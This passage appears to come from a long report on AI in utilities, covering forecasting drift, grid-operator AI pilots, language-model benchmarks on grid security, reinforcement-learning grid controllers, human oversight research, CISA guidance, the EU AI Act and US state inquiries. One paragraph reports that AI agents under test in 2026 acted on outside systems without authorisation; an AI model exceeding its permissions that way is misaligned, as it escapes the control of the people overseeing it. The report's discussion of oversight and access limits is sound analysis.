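A model can also become less accurate without anyone changing it, which engineers call drift. Suppose a model learned a city's noon demand in 2023, and new rooftop solar panels have since reduced that demand by 1% each year. By 2026 its noon forecast is about 3% too high. A written formula would go out of date too, but an engineer could find the old number and correct it. A learned model needs retraining on newer data and then full retesting, because retraining can change its other outputs.

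Language models can also produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations, because they learn to predict which words are likely to come next, as AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* explains. *PS-HalluBench* (2026) tested ten language models on 200 questions about power systems. It describes models that rely on nonexistent connections between lines, recommend actions that break operating limits, and answer confidently when essential information is missing. Giving the models a verified map of the network and results from an ordinary power-flow program made their conclusions more reliable.

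### Customer service and billing

Con Edison, New York City's utility, says it uses AI "to improve customer service", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. That could mean anything from sorting emails to answering the telephone. The risk depends mainly on what the software can change. Software that only drafts replies for a clerk doesn't change the account, but software that can close a complaint or remove a hold on disconnection can repeat the mistake made in Richmond, where an employee closed the wrong repair ticket and left Lily Shin's taps dripping.

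A language model might help staff with billing exceptions by reading the notes on each case and grouping similar ones. At Hydro One, this could have helped staff find the software faults behind many of the exceptions sooner. The ordinary billing program should still do the arithmetic, because staff can check its calculation line by line.

A public utility's chatbot that can only explain bills would not by itself meet the standard the Supreme Court set in *Craft*, because customers must also be able to reach an employee with the power to correct their bills.

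### Forecasting and inspection

Forecasting and inspection seem to be the most routine uses. According to Utility Dive, utilities already use deep learning, a form of machine learning with many layers of weights, for tasks including load forecasting, weather forecasting and managing trees near power lines. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation, and Con Edison uses it to look for equipment problems before they affect customers. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) also lists prioritising maintenance as a use.

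Better tree inspection could matter a great deal, since FirstEnergy's inspection flights did not prevent its power lines from touching trees in 2003. Software that measures the gap between lines and trees in every drone image could flag the worst places for a crew to visit. These reports show that utilities use such tools, but they don't give the number of faults found or missed.

Models that forecast demand are easier to check than models that inspect poles, because a utility can compare the forecast with actual demand the next day. If crews visit only the poles that a model has flagged, they find its false alarms but not the damaged poles it missed. To estimate how many it missed, the utility also has to send crews to a random sample of unflagged poles.

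### A forecast meets a lockdown

Suppose a town's offices use 400 MW on a mild weekday and its homes use 500 MW. A model whose only inputs are the weather and the day of the week learns to forecast 900 MW for such a day. Then the government closes the offices, and their use falls to 150 MW while the homes' use rises to 620 MW, for a total of 770 MW. The model still forecasts 900 MW, which is 130 MW (17%) too high, because its inputs are still those of a mild weekday.

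The utility could let the model correct 30% of its latest error each weekday. The error then falls to 91 MW on the second day, 64 MW on the third and about 5 MW on the tenth. But when the offices reopen, the correction is still in place, and the forecast is about 130 MW too low. A low forecast is more dangerous than a high one, because the utility may have scheduled too few generators.

Real forecasts had the same problem in spring 2020. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) found that the California grid operator's forecasts were 1.28% too high in April 2019 and 5.39% too high in April 2020. At a demand of 22,000 MW, the error would have grown from about 280 MW to nearly 1,190 MW, which is more than many power stations produce. In Germany, forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high. The error shrank even though people's habits had changed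 greatly, so a utility that tracked only the size of the error would have seen an improvement.

Older forecasting models can fail in the same way as the newest AI. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, explain that forecasting models in general learn from past data and rely on the calendar or the weather. Their adaptive versions, which adjusted as new data arrived and also learned from Italy's earlier lockdown, made significantly smaller errors than traditional models. Going back to the old model after lockdown wasn't safe either. Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, found that electricity use at a group of buildings in central Melbourne did not fully return to its earlier pattern once restrictions ended.

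People had an advantage over the models here, because a forecaster who heard the lockdown announced on the evening news knew the next day's figure would be too high and could lower it by hand.

### Advice to control-room staff

Software that advises operators is a step closer to the equipment. California's grid operator, CAISO, announced a pilot of such software in July 2025. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) calls it the first use of generative AI by a US grid operator. The tool handles requests to take lines or power stations out of service for maintenance. CAISO receives many of these requests, and staff check each one because a mistake can cause trouble in the control room.

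Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that CAISO wanted the tool to flag unusual requests, work out which parts of the grid they affected and suggest next steps. Before answering a question, it would search past requests and operating procedures, and it would cite the ones it used so that operators could look them up. Operators would still make the final decision. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the supplier divided the work among several AI agents and was testing each separately, partly to prevent hallucinations. One agent, for example, only extracts keywords from reports.

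Outage records are a sensible place to start, because a wrong outage schedule helped keep MISO's estimator out of action in 2003. A tool that checked the schedule against other records might have exposed the mistake. But CAISO's descriptions give aims, not measured results. An operator's right to refuse a suggestion is also limited protection, since the students in Skitka's experiment often followed bad advice they were free to ignore.

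US national laboratories are at an earlier stage. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation by the National Laboratory of the Rockies, introduces eGridGPT, which combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid. Its proposed uses include running 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes and interpreting 1,000 alarms an hour. That alarm rate is about 167 every ten minutes, and ISA-18.2 counts more than ten in that time as a flood. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing other tools with Amazon Web Services in its own operations centre. AZoM reports that these tools combine machine learning with programmed knowledge of physics to make hallucinations less likely.

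Some projects have only been announced. In May 2026 the software company Air Space Intelligence (2026) said it would supply National Grid with planning recommendations and outage maps. Its press release describes what the software is meant to do and gives no results.

### The Genesis Mission

Much of the US government's support for AI on the grid comes through the Genesis Mission, a research programme that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. POWER Magazine's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* reports that one of the mission's targets is to make decisions on connecting new power plants and large customers to the grid up to 100 times faster. For each decision, engineers must simulate the grid with the new plant or customer connected and check what happens when other equipment fails.

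The Department of Energy announced the first big round of Genesis Mission projects on 22 July 2026. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (Department of Energy, 2026) lists 278 selected projects in many fields. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes the grid projects as tools for managing operations, speeding up connection studies and supporting operators in real time. For one of them, Arizona State University will develop a planning tool for working through possible scenarios faster (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026).

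These are research projects, and the department warned that selection was not a commitment to fund them. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that most awards went to small teams in a first phase. The programme's first-year total had reached 297 projects by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

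A larger grid award followed in the second phase. ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model* reports that Brookhaven National Laboratory will lead a three-year, $14.2 million project to build GridFM, a general-purpose model of the US grid. The goal is to run a billion simulations of new demand in a day. Con Edison, National Grid and other utilities are partners, and utilities will supply real operating data, which many academic projects lack. Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026) reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is separately working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning.

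### Language models look for dangerous failures

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether four language models could do part of a grid engineer's job. Each model had to work out which pairs of failures would cause the worst overloads in a simulated grid with 46 lines and transformers. It had tools that ranked the pairs roughly, and it could run an exact check on 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. It then had to submit a list of the 20 worst.

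The researchers repeated the test on eight versions of the grid with different demand and generation. They compared the models with simple programs that had the same limit of 80 checks. A model or program got credit only for pairs it had both checked and submitted.

| Method | Average number of pairs checked | Share of the 20 worst pairs submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 80 | 52% |
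| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8% |
| Random choice | 80 | 8% |
| Command-R | 19 | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1% |

GPT-5.5 did much better than chance but worse than a simple rule based on load, which it could have followed because one of its tools ranked by load. On average, the worst pair it found was 96% as severe as the true worst, while the rule found the worst pair every time. GPT-5.5's results also varied a lot between versions of the grid, and an operator can't easily rely on an assistant whose good and bad results look alike.

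Of the other models, Mistral-Nemo stopped with most of its checks unused, and Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but usually didn't submit a list. The models could also propose changes to generation that would reduce the danger. None did, but one of the simple programs proposed changes that cut the overloads by about 8%.

Newer language models may do better, and Mylonas and colleagues did not intend the test as a final ranking. The more lasting lesson is to record every tool a model uses and every result it receives, as this test did, so that researchers can tell a model that found nothing from one that found a danger and failed to report it.

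### Software that operates the grid

AI that acts without an operator's approval has started mostly at the edges of the grid. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the research organisation RAND, describes systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings and others that shift electricity use to cheaper hours. In RAND's model of one very cold week in Europe, AI control of heating and cooling more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Shifting demand improved reserves but hardly changed prices, and AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

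Researchers have tested software for controlling the main power network in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. Most of the leading entrants used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, is rewarded when they work, and gradually adjusts its weights to earn more reward. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) records that the 2019 network had only 20 lines. The organisers used larger networks from 2020.

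*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports on a competition held in late 2020. Each program had to run a simulated grid for a week, making a decision every five minutes. It could change how lines connected at substations, which cost little, or change what power stations produced, which cost more. It lost if any customers went without power. There were two contests. In one, an opponent kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines. In the other, the grid had a mix of wind, solar and conventional power that had not appeared in training.

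Each program's score was its average over 24 such weeks. A program that lasted as long as one that did nothing scored 0 for that week. Lasting the whole week earned 80 points, and saving on costs could add another 20. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both contests, with 59 points against the opponent and 51 on the unfamiliar mixes.

Learning helped much more in the contest against the opponent than in the one with unfamiliar mixes. On the unfamiliar mixes, a program that used no machine learning came second with a score of 49. It simulated each of 200 useful actions and picked the best. Against the opponent, a similar program came fifth with 41, 18 points behind Baidu's. The learning programs also simulated the actions they ranked highest before choosing one, so their designers did not rely entirely on learning.

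No program completed every week. Every program failed in nine of the 24 weeks against the opponent, and nearly all of those weeks were in winter, when demand was high. Every program also failed in seven of the weeks with unfamiliar mixes, all with 27% or 32% renewable power. The training data had covered 10% to 30%, so only the weeks at 32% fell outside that range, and unfamiliarity can't explain all the failures. Some of the weeks may have been too hard for any controller.

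*Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) tested later programs on a longer task, measuring how much of a run of 8,064 steps each type survived. The run would be four weeks long at five minutes a step. One basic learning method lasted 1.1% of the run, or about seven hours, and the best of the simpler methods lasted 51.2%. A program that searched ahead through possible moves, like the game-playing program AlphaZero, was more reliable, but it needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for the strongest existing method.

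Each of those programs controlled a grid alone. RAND ran thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators and gradually gave more of them AI. The grid performed well at first, then got worse once enough operators had AI. The operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and the others could not understand those actions or respond well to the resulting swings. The data centres in Virginia had a similar problem without any AI.

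### What the simulators leave out

Every program in the 2020 competition could see the complete and correct state of the grid, which real operators can't, as MISO's wrong line records and Taum Sauk's displaced sensors showed. A program that scores well with perfect readings could quickly take the wrong action when given bad ones. In several studies by Georgia Tech's laboratory for the security of physical systems, false or manipulated data misled AI systems, according to the university's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026).

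Five-minute steps also miss the fastest events. Spain's three groups of generators disconnected within 20 seconds, so the whole cascade would have fitted between two decisions. The experiment by Mylonas and colleagues left out voltage, reactive power and the limits on what each generator could do. It could not have shown that Spain was in danger, because the danger came from high voltage. The researchers say the experiment doesn't replace a full security analysis.

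A utility can reduce these gaps before it relies on such a program. It can run the program alongside the control room for a year, without letting it send commands, and compare its choices with the operators'. It can also deliberately corrupt some of the readings. But a quiet year contains few emergencies, and RAND warns that AI could behave erratically in the kinds of disaster its training data barely cover.

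### What AI could improve

The best argument for AI in the control room is that it could examine many more possibilities. If an exact calculation takes a tenth of a second, one computer takes almost 14 hours to test all 499,500 pairs of failures in a grid with 1,000 elements, and by then the grid has changed. If a learned model could scan every pair in a minute and pick out the 5,000 that look most dangerous, the exact program could check those in a little over eight minutes. Operators would then get useful warnings many times a day, where they had none before.

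With this arrangement, the model's false alarms do little harm because the exact program rejects them. Its misses are more serious because nobody checks the pairs it leaves out. The utility could count the dangerous pairs the model missed by running the full 14-hour test overnight on a saved copy of the grid.

During an alarm flood, AI could group hundreds of messages under a few likely causes. Even an imperfect summary would have been better than the late printouts at Three Mile Island. Operators would still need the full list of messages, and a separate test alarm to show that the summary was working.

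People can also learn from these programs without letting them run anything. Marot and colleagues found that the best ones could carry out long, successful sequences of actions even under strong disturbances, and suggested that these sequences could teach operators how flexible their grids are. An engineer can study such a sequence for a week, test it in other software and add it to the operating manual, without having to trust the model to make split-second decisions.

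### Evidence of harm

Evidence that learned models have caused harm in utility billing or control is thin. New York's utility regulator, which in September 2026 ordered companies to list their uses of AI, wrote of "potential risks". RAND based its warning about many operators using AI at once on simulations. The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because most are advisory or new, and a utility may not recognise the harm when it happens. An expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". If an operator made a poor decision after a wrong forecast, investigators might blame only the operator.

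A utility could keep the same kind of record as the language-model experiment did: what the model received, which version was running, what it recommended and what the person did next. Without such a record, investigators would lack evidence, as they did in Spain, where they had no recordings from some plants.

In 2026 AI agents under test also acted on outside computer systems without authorisation. Those incidents show that instructions and test environments can fail to keep an agent within its limits. They are not evidence that an agent has operated a utility's equipment, or of how likely one in a control room would be to try. A utility can still prepare by limiting what the agent's account can do. An assistant that checks maintenance requests needs to read the outage records but doesn't need a connection that can open a breaker. Telling it to ask before acting is weaker protection, because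 that relies on the agent that might go wrong to follow the instruction.

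## Who answers for an automated decision: duties and law to 2026

An AI agent that opens the wrong breaker can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so a person or organisation has to answer for it. Deciding who pays is easier than deciding who is to blame, because the law can make a company pay for damage from a faulty product even if nobody was careless. Most people think it unfair to blame someone for something they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a machine that learns from data may behave in ways its makers did not foresee.

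### Theories of responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines could leave nobody to blame. People normally hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible because that party knows what the machine will do and can control it. If the machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, both may know and control too little to deserve the blame. Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

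The bug that stopped FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003 was almost impossible to predict, but NERC still identified five human failures behind its effects, including the lack of any system to detect that the alarms had stopped. A learned model may be harder to predict than that program, but its owner can test it, monitor it and keep a way to switch it off. In a utility, Matthias's responsibility gap probably covers only the harm that would have happened even if everyone had taken those precautions.

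In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people can wrongly blame operators for the failures of systems they barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Three Mile Island. The operators there were partly responsible because they controlled the emergency pumps, but they had not designed the misleading gauge or written the training.

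*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed two conditions for human control of such systems, mainly with weapons in mind. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

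Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A protective relay can meet both if an engineer chose its setting for a good reason, keeps it up to date and answers for it. The trains that stopped around London in 2019 failed the tracking condition, because software meant to lock out dangerously faulty trains also locked out trains with no such fault.

Others reply that owners and managers remain responsible whatever the machine does. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that the technology does not make a responsibility gap inevitable, because people decide how to assign responsibility when they develop and adopt it. In 2026, for example, Richmond accepted ultimate responsibility to its customers for their bills, although it still needed its vendor's help to correct some of them.

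This last position seems the most useful starting point for utilities, because the utility chose the system, collects the money and holds the customers' records. But if the utility only pays a fine after a failure, the engineer who could have prevented it may be no better able to prevent the next one. The utility therefore also needs to name the people responsible for particular settings, tests and decisions, and give them what they need to do the job.

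### What a human supervisor needs

A supervisor needs sources of information besides the machine. If an AI program reports that a line is safe, the operator should be able to check this with a direct reading or a call to the substation.

The supervisor also needs time. Suppose a transformer will disconnect in ten minutes, and a program takes two minutes to recommend a way to relieve it. The operator needs three minutes to understand the recommendation, four to check it with a neighbouring utility and two to carry it out. The total is 11 minutes, so the operator has to skip the check or act too late. If a utility can't make more time, it should use automatic protection whose settings somebody has tested beforehand, because asking for approval would add delay without a real check.

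Operators need practice to be competent, as Bainbridge argued, and some of that practice has to happen with the automation switched off. An operator who has only ever approved a program's plans may not be able to produce one. Staff who review AI recommendations also need to know the conditions in which the program tends to fail.

Grid operators have the authority to cut off load, and American pipeline companies must define their controllers' authority, but operators and controllers may still hesitate to act if they could lose their jobs over a needless shutdown. A supervisor who must fill in a form and wait for a manager before overruling the machine has little authority in an emergency.

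Finally, a utility needs a way to work without the computer. On 23 December 2015, a cyberattack on three regional electricity companies in Ukraine cut power to about 225,000 customers. The control rooms could no longer operate the affected substations remotely, so the companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand. They restored power within about six hours but needed months to get their control systems fully working.

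This worked because the breakers still had manual controls and the companies had enough people who could use them. If a crew needs 40 minutes to reach a substation and ten to restore it, ten crews can restore 30 substations in three rounds, or two and a half hours. If the company has cut the number of crews to five because it can now switch everything remotely, the cut seems harmless while the remote controls work, but when they fail, the same job takes five hours.

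Manual operation is also too slow for some failures. In Spain in 2025, operators switching reactors by hand could not keep up with a voltage rise that lasted seconds. Ukraine's crews had time to work by hand because they were restoring supply after the disturbance was over.

A billing office also needs a fallback that lets staff stop automatic withdrawals and disconnections, take payments and correct an urgent bill while the main system is down. Longview did part of this when it suspended late fees and disconnections during its changeover.

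### Does human oversight work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan School of Information reviewed 41 such policies and found that people are often unable to do the checking expected of them. He also found that the policies make it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm, because a person appears to be in charge, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the algorithm's faults.

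Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval.

Skitka's experiments support Green's doubts about human review, although the computer aid improved students' responses to events it announced correctly. A utility could reasonably use a helpful but imperfect program, as long as it doesn't rely on the reviewer to catch most of the program's mistakes.

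*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that people in automated systems can serve many purposes besides correcting errors. A person may keep a service going when the machine breaks down, slow down a hasty process, or treat the people it affects with respect. The employee whom the *Craft* ruling requires public utilities to provide is a good example. That employee might never notice a wrong bill in a long queue, but can correct one when a customer brings the evidence.

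Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat oversight as something an organisation can design well or badly. They argue that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The last two conditions can fail when a reviewer is too tired to check properly or earns a bonus for clearing cases quickly.

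Green's criticism may also apply less strongly to some utility work. A billing clerk who doubts a figure can send somebody to read the meter, while a judge given an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant will commit another crime can't look up the right answer. Oversight should work better when reviewers have an easy, independent way to check, but a utility still has to measure whether they use it.

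### The guidance of December 2025

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology. The agencies say that predictive models are typically used near the equipment, for instance to spot early signs of a fault, while language models are typically used in business offices, perhaps on data copied from the plant.

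Most of the risks they list are familiar from older machines:

| Risk from AI | A similar failure without AI |
|---|---|
| Bad sensor data leads to bad decisions | Taum Sauk's level sensors moved inside their pipe |
| Conditions change and the model becomes less accurate | Power flows at Niagara grew until they reached an old relay setting |
| False or excessive alarms distract operators | More than 100 alarms sounded early in the Three Mile Island accident |
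| Operators miss what the machine misses | FirstEnergy's operators took silent alarms as good news |
| Nobody can explain what the machine did | Investigators could not fully explain why small British generators disconnected |

The agencies also warn that intruders could manipulate a model or its data, and that staff could lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Adding AI usually makes the whole system more complex. They therefore advise utilities to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. That is sensible advice, since in the test by Mylonas and colleagues a simple rule beat GPT-5.5 at finding dangerous pairs of failures.

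Their firmest limit is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can hallucinate. A model that summarises 500 alarms is a borderline case. It makes no safety decision itself, but if it leaves out the important alarm, the operator may make the wrong decision. A utility that takes the limit seriously should also apply it to summaries that operators rely on in an emergency.

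CISA and its partners advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because trouble can grow before operators notice it. They suggest building in points where a person must step in. For example, a program might be allowed to keep a water main between 4 and 6 bar, but need an operator's approval to go outside that range, or whenever a separate gauge disagrees with its reading. The range and the second gauge provide much of the protection, because they don't depend on the operator watching all day.

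The agencies want staff to learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. They also want each AI system's decisions logged under its own identity. If an AI agent uses an operator's account, investigators will have the same problem they had with the login that Olympic's controllers shared.

Operators should also know how often the system is wrong, and compare its false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model watches 1,000 pumps, of which ten will fail next month. It flags nine of the ten, but also flags 5% of the 990 good pumps, or about 50. The maintenance team gets about 59 warnings, roughly six in seven of them false. The team then has good reason to start ignoring the model, even though the supplier can truthfully say that it detects 90% of failures.

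Under the rules on fallback, a utility should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must become before the equipment returns to ordinary automation or manual control. It should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and insist on contract terms that let it switch off AI features. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI but the AI has no standing connection back into the plant. This limits the harm that an intruder or a misbehaving agent can do.

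BP and several technology companies contributed to the document, but nobody has to follow it. It sets no staffing level and no schedule for staff to practise running equipment without AI. The agencies also admit that current international AI standards mostly cover office systems, and that tools for explaining a model's decisions may not be adequate for industrial equipment.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns some of this advice into law. It sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, critical digital infrastructure, and road traffic.

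A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, but that the infrastructure can function without. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

This definition leaves some important tools in doubt. A model that detects dangerous pressure and triggers a shutdown is probably covered, while a demand forecast that the company uses to buy next month's electricity probably isn't. Lawyers could argue either way about a similar forecast that operators use to decide how much reserve to keep, because a bad one could endanger supply. A system on the high-risk list can also be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs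 only a narrow procedural task. Its provider, the company that supplies it, makes that assessment first and must document it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's training result suggests that this awareness helps people avoid following wrong advice, but not notice events the machine fails to flag.

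Automated systems in a utility can be difficult to stop safely. If a program is holding down the voltage in part of a grid, switching it off may cause the emergency the operator wanted to avoid. A safe stop control would have to hand the job to another controller, and somebody would have to test that handover.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. A utility must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, stop using it if it appears to create a serious enough risk, and report serious incidents, which include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It must generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever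 is higher.

These articles cover most of what a supervisor needs. But Article 26 doesn't mention time, so a utility could assign a trained operator with full authority and still give that person 20 systems to watch. The two articles also don't require a utility to keep enough crews to run its network by hand.

The Act also gives the public less information about safety components in critical infrastructure than about most other high-risk systems. It requires some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and it gives many people the right to an explanation of a decision that affects them, but neither rule covers these components. Security is a reason for some secrecy, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether operators can overrule the machine in practice.

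Billing falls mostly under other rules. An AI system that evaluates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, and the Act's introductory text cites access to electricity as one reason. A program that sorts billing exceptions or answers questions about bills may not be high-risk. Separate EU data-protection law gives people some protection against fully automated decisions with serious effects, which could include a disconnection.

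The high-risk duties for utilities were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, including those in utilities.

The delay gives the bodies writing technical standards more time, and a utility can't easily comply with a duty if nobody has specified how to test for compliance. But it also extends a loophole in the Act's transitional rule, which generally covers systems already in use when the duties begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could install a system in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems that public authorities use have a later deadline.

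### American law and the state inquiries

The United States has no equivalent law, but utilities that use AI still have their existing duties. NERC's reliability standards carry penalties for both intentional and unintentional violations, according to a law firm's overview for power companies (Mondaq, 2026). When NERC sets a penalty, it considers whether managers were involved in an intentional violation, whether the company reported the violation itself and whether it had a compliance programme. The lawyers consider it an open question whether a violation by an AI system carries the same legal exposure as one by a person. If it didn't, a company could reduce its legal risk by replacing its operators with AI, even though the rules are meant to keep the grid reliable.

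NERC's security standards may be a more immediate obstacle to models that retrain themselves, because they require companies to control changes to systems that can reach important grid equipment. A company whose model retrains every night may have 365 changes a year to record and test. The simplest solution is to freeze the model and update it a few times a year, although it may become less accurate between updates.

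After a failure, an injured person might sue the vendor over a defective algorithm or the power company for careless testing and supervision. Mondaq also raises strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for AI that controls especially dangerous equipment. Standard insurance policies may exclude AI-related losses, so a small utility that depends on its vendor to pay for them should check the contract and the vendor's finances.

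State regulators began by asking utilities how they use AI. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) announces a case opened on 24 March, in which the commissioner asked electricity, gas and larger water companies about their use of AI in areas such as forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. The case's full title refers to using AI to deliver energy and water "more efficiently and reliably", so the inquiry began with the expected benefits as well as the risks. According to Targeted News Service, the commission held its workshop on 21 October. No rule appears to have followed yet.

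On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, starting within 60 days. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reports that the reviews will cover how utilities use AI and which types they use, and that the commission will use the answers to decide what rules it needs. Dennis DiBari, of the state's Department of Public Service, called a possible failure or misconfiguration a "new risk category".

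*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) describes the order as covering gas, water and electric utilities. Utility Dive reports that the regulators knew of some uses and pointed to GridCARE, which National Grid uses to help free up grid capacity for large new customers. But they also said that the real extent of AI in the state's utilities "remains unclear". New York is collecting evidence after utilities have started using these systems, whereas Green would want it beforehand.

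If the 60 days ran from the vote, the first reports were due on 16 November. National Grid said it would provide the inventory, but there appears to be no public account of what any utility filed. An inventory would be a useful start, since a regulator can't inspect a system it doesn't know about. To learn whether people are in control, the commission would also need to ask how often staff overrule each system, how often they were right to, and when they last worked without it. Reporting twice a year may also be too infrequent for some models, since one retrained weekly would go through about 26 versions between reports.

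In Connecticut, Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman, who represents utility customers, asked the state's utility regulator on 13 October to open a wide review of utilities' use of AI. They want utilities to report every AI system, its purpose, the level of human oversight and the rules for using it, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*. The review would include customer systems, smart metering, water treatment and outside vendors. Keller (2026) notes in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* that the petition cites statements by the energy companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI. The regulator doesn't appear to have announced a decision.

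The officials offered some evidence of harm, but it is weak. They said that recent wildfires in California were ten times bigger than a utility's AI forecast. That is a serious error, but it doesn't show that an older model would have done better, or that crews would have acted differently with a better forecast. They also cited reports that conventional weather models had predicted a storm in February better than AI models, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether any utility in the region had used the AI models. Tong made a better argument from the lack of information. "We need to know exactly where, why and how it is being deployed," he said.

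All three states are asking utilities to describe their own systems. Hydro One's assurances to its regulator in 2013 show why those descriptions may not be enough. A regulator can also compare them with customer complaints, interview the staff who use the systems, and watch a drill in which the AI stops working.

### When the computer's record is the evidence

Many disputes after a failure depend on records, and English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't. Until 1999, legislation required anyone relying on a computer record as evidence to show that the machine had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that rule, partly because proving this had become burdensome for computers that usually worked.

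The Post Office scandal showed how much harm could come from the courts' presumption that a computer was working correctly. Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran many of those branches. More than 900 of them were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In theory they could challenge the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records they needed. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon's bugs could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

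Harvey Sande had the same difficulty in his dispute with PG&E, but he faced only a gas bill, while some sub-postmasters went to prison.

Requiring a full technical investigation for every computer record would make even simple cases slow and expensive. A group including the barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists proposed a compromise in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*. Whoever relies on the record would first disclose the system's known errors, security checks and history of changes, and the court could then decide whether it needed more proof. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption that computers work correctly, as it applies in criminal cases.

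A 2024 EU directive treats software as a product, so a person who suffers injury or property damage can claim from its maker without proving carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. If a faulty AI controller floods a house, the owner may benefit from these rules. They don't cover purely financial losses, so a customer with a wrong bill still depends on the utility's complaints process and on obtaining its records.
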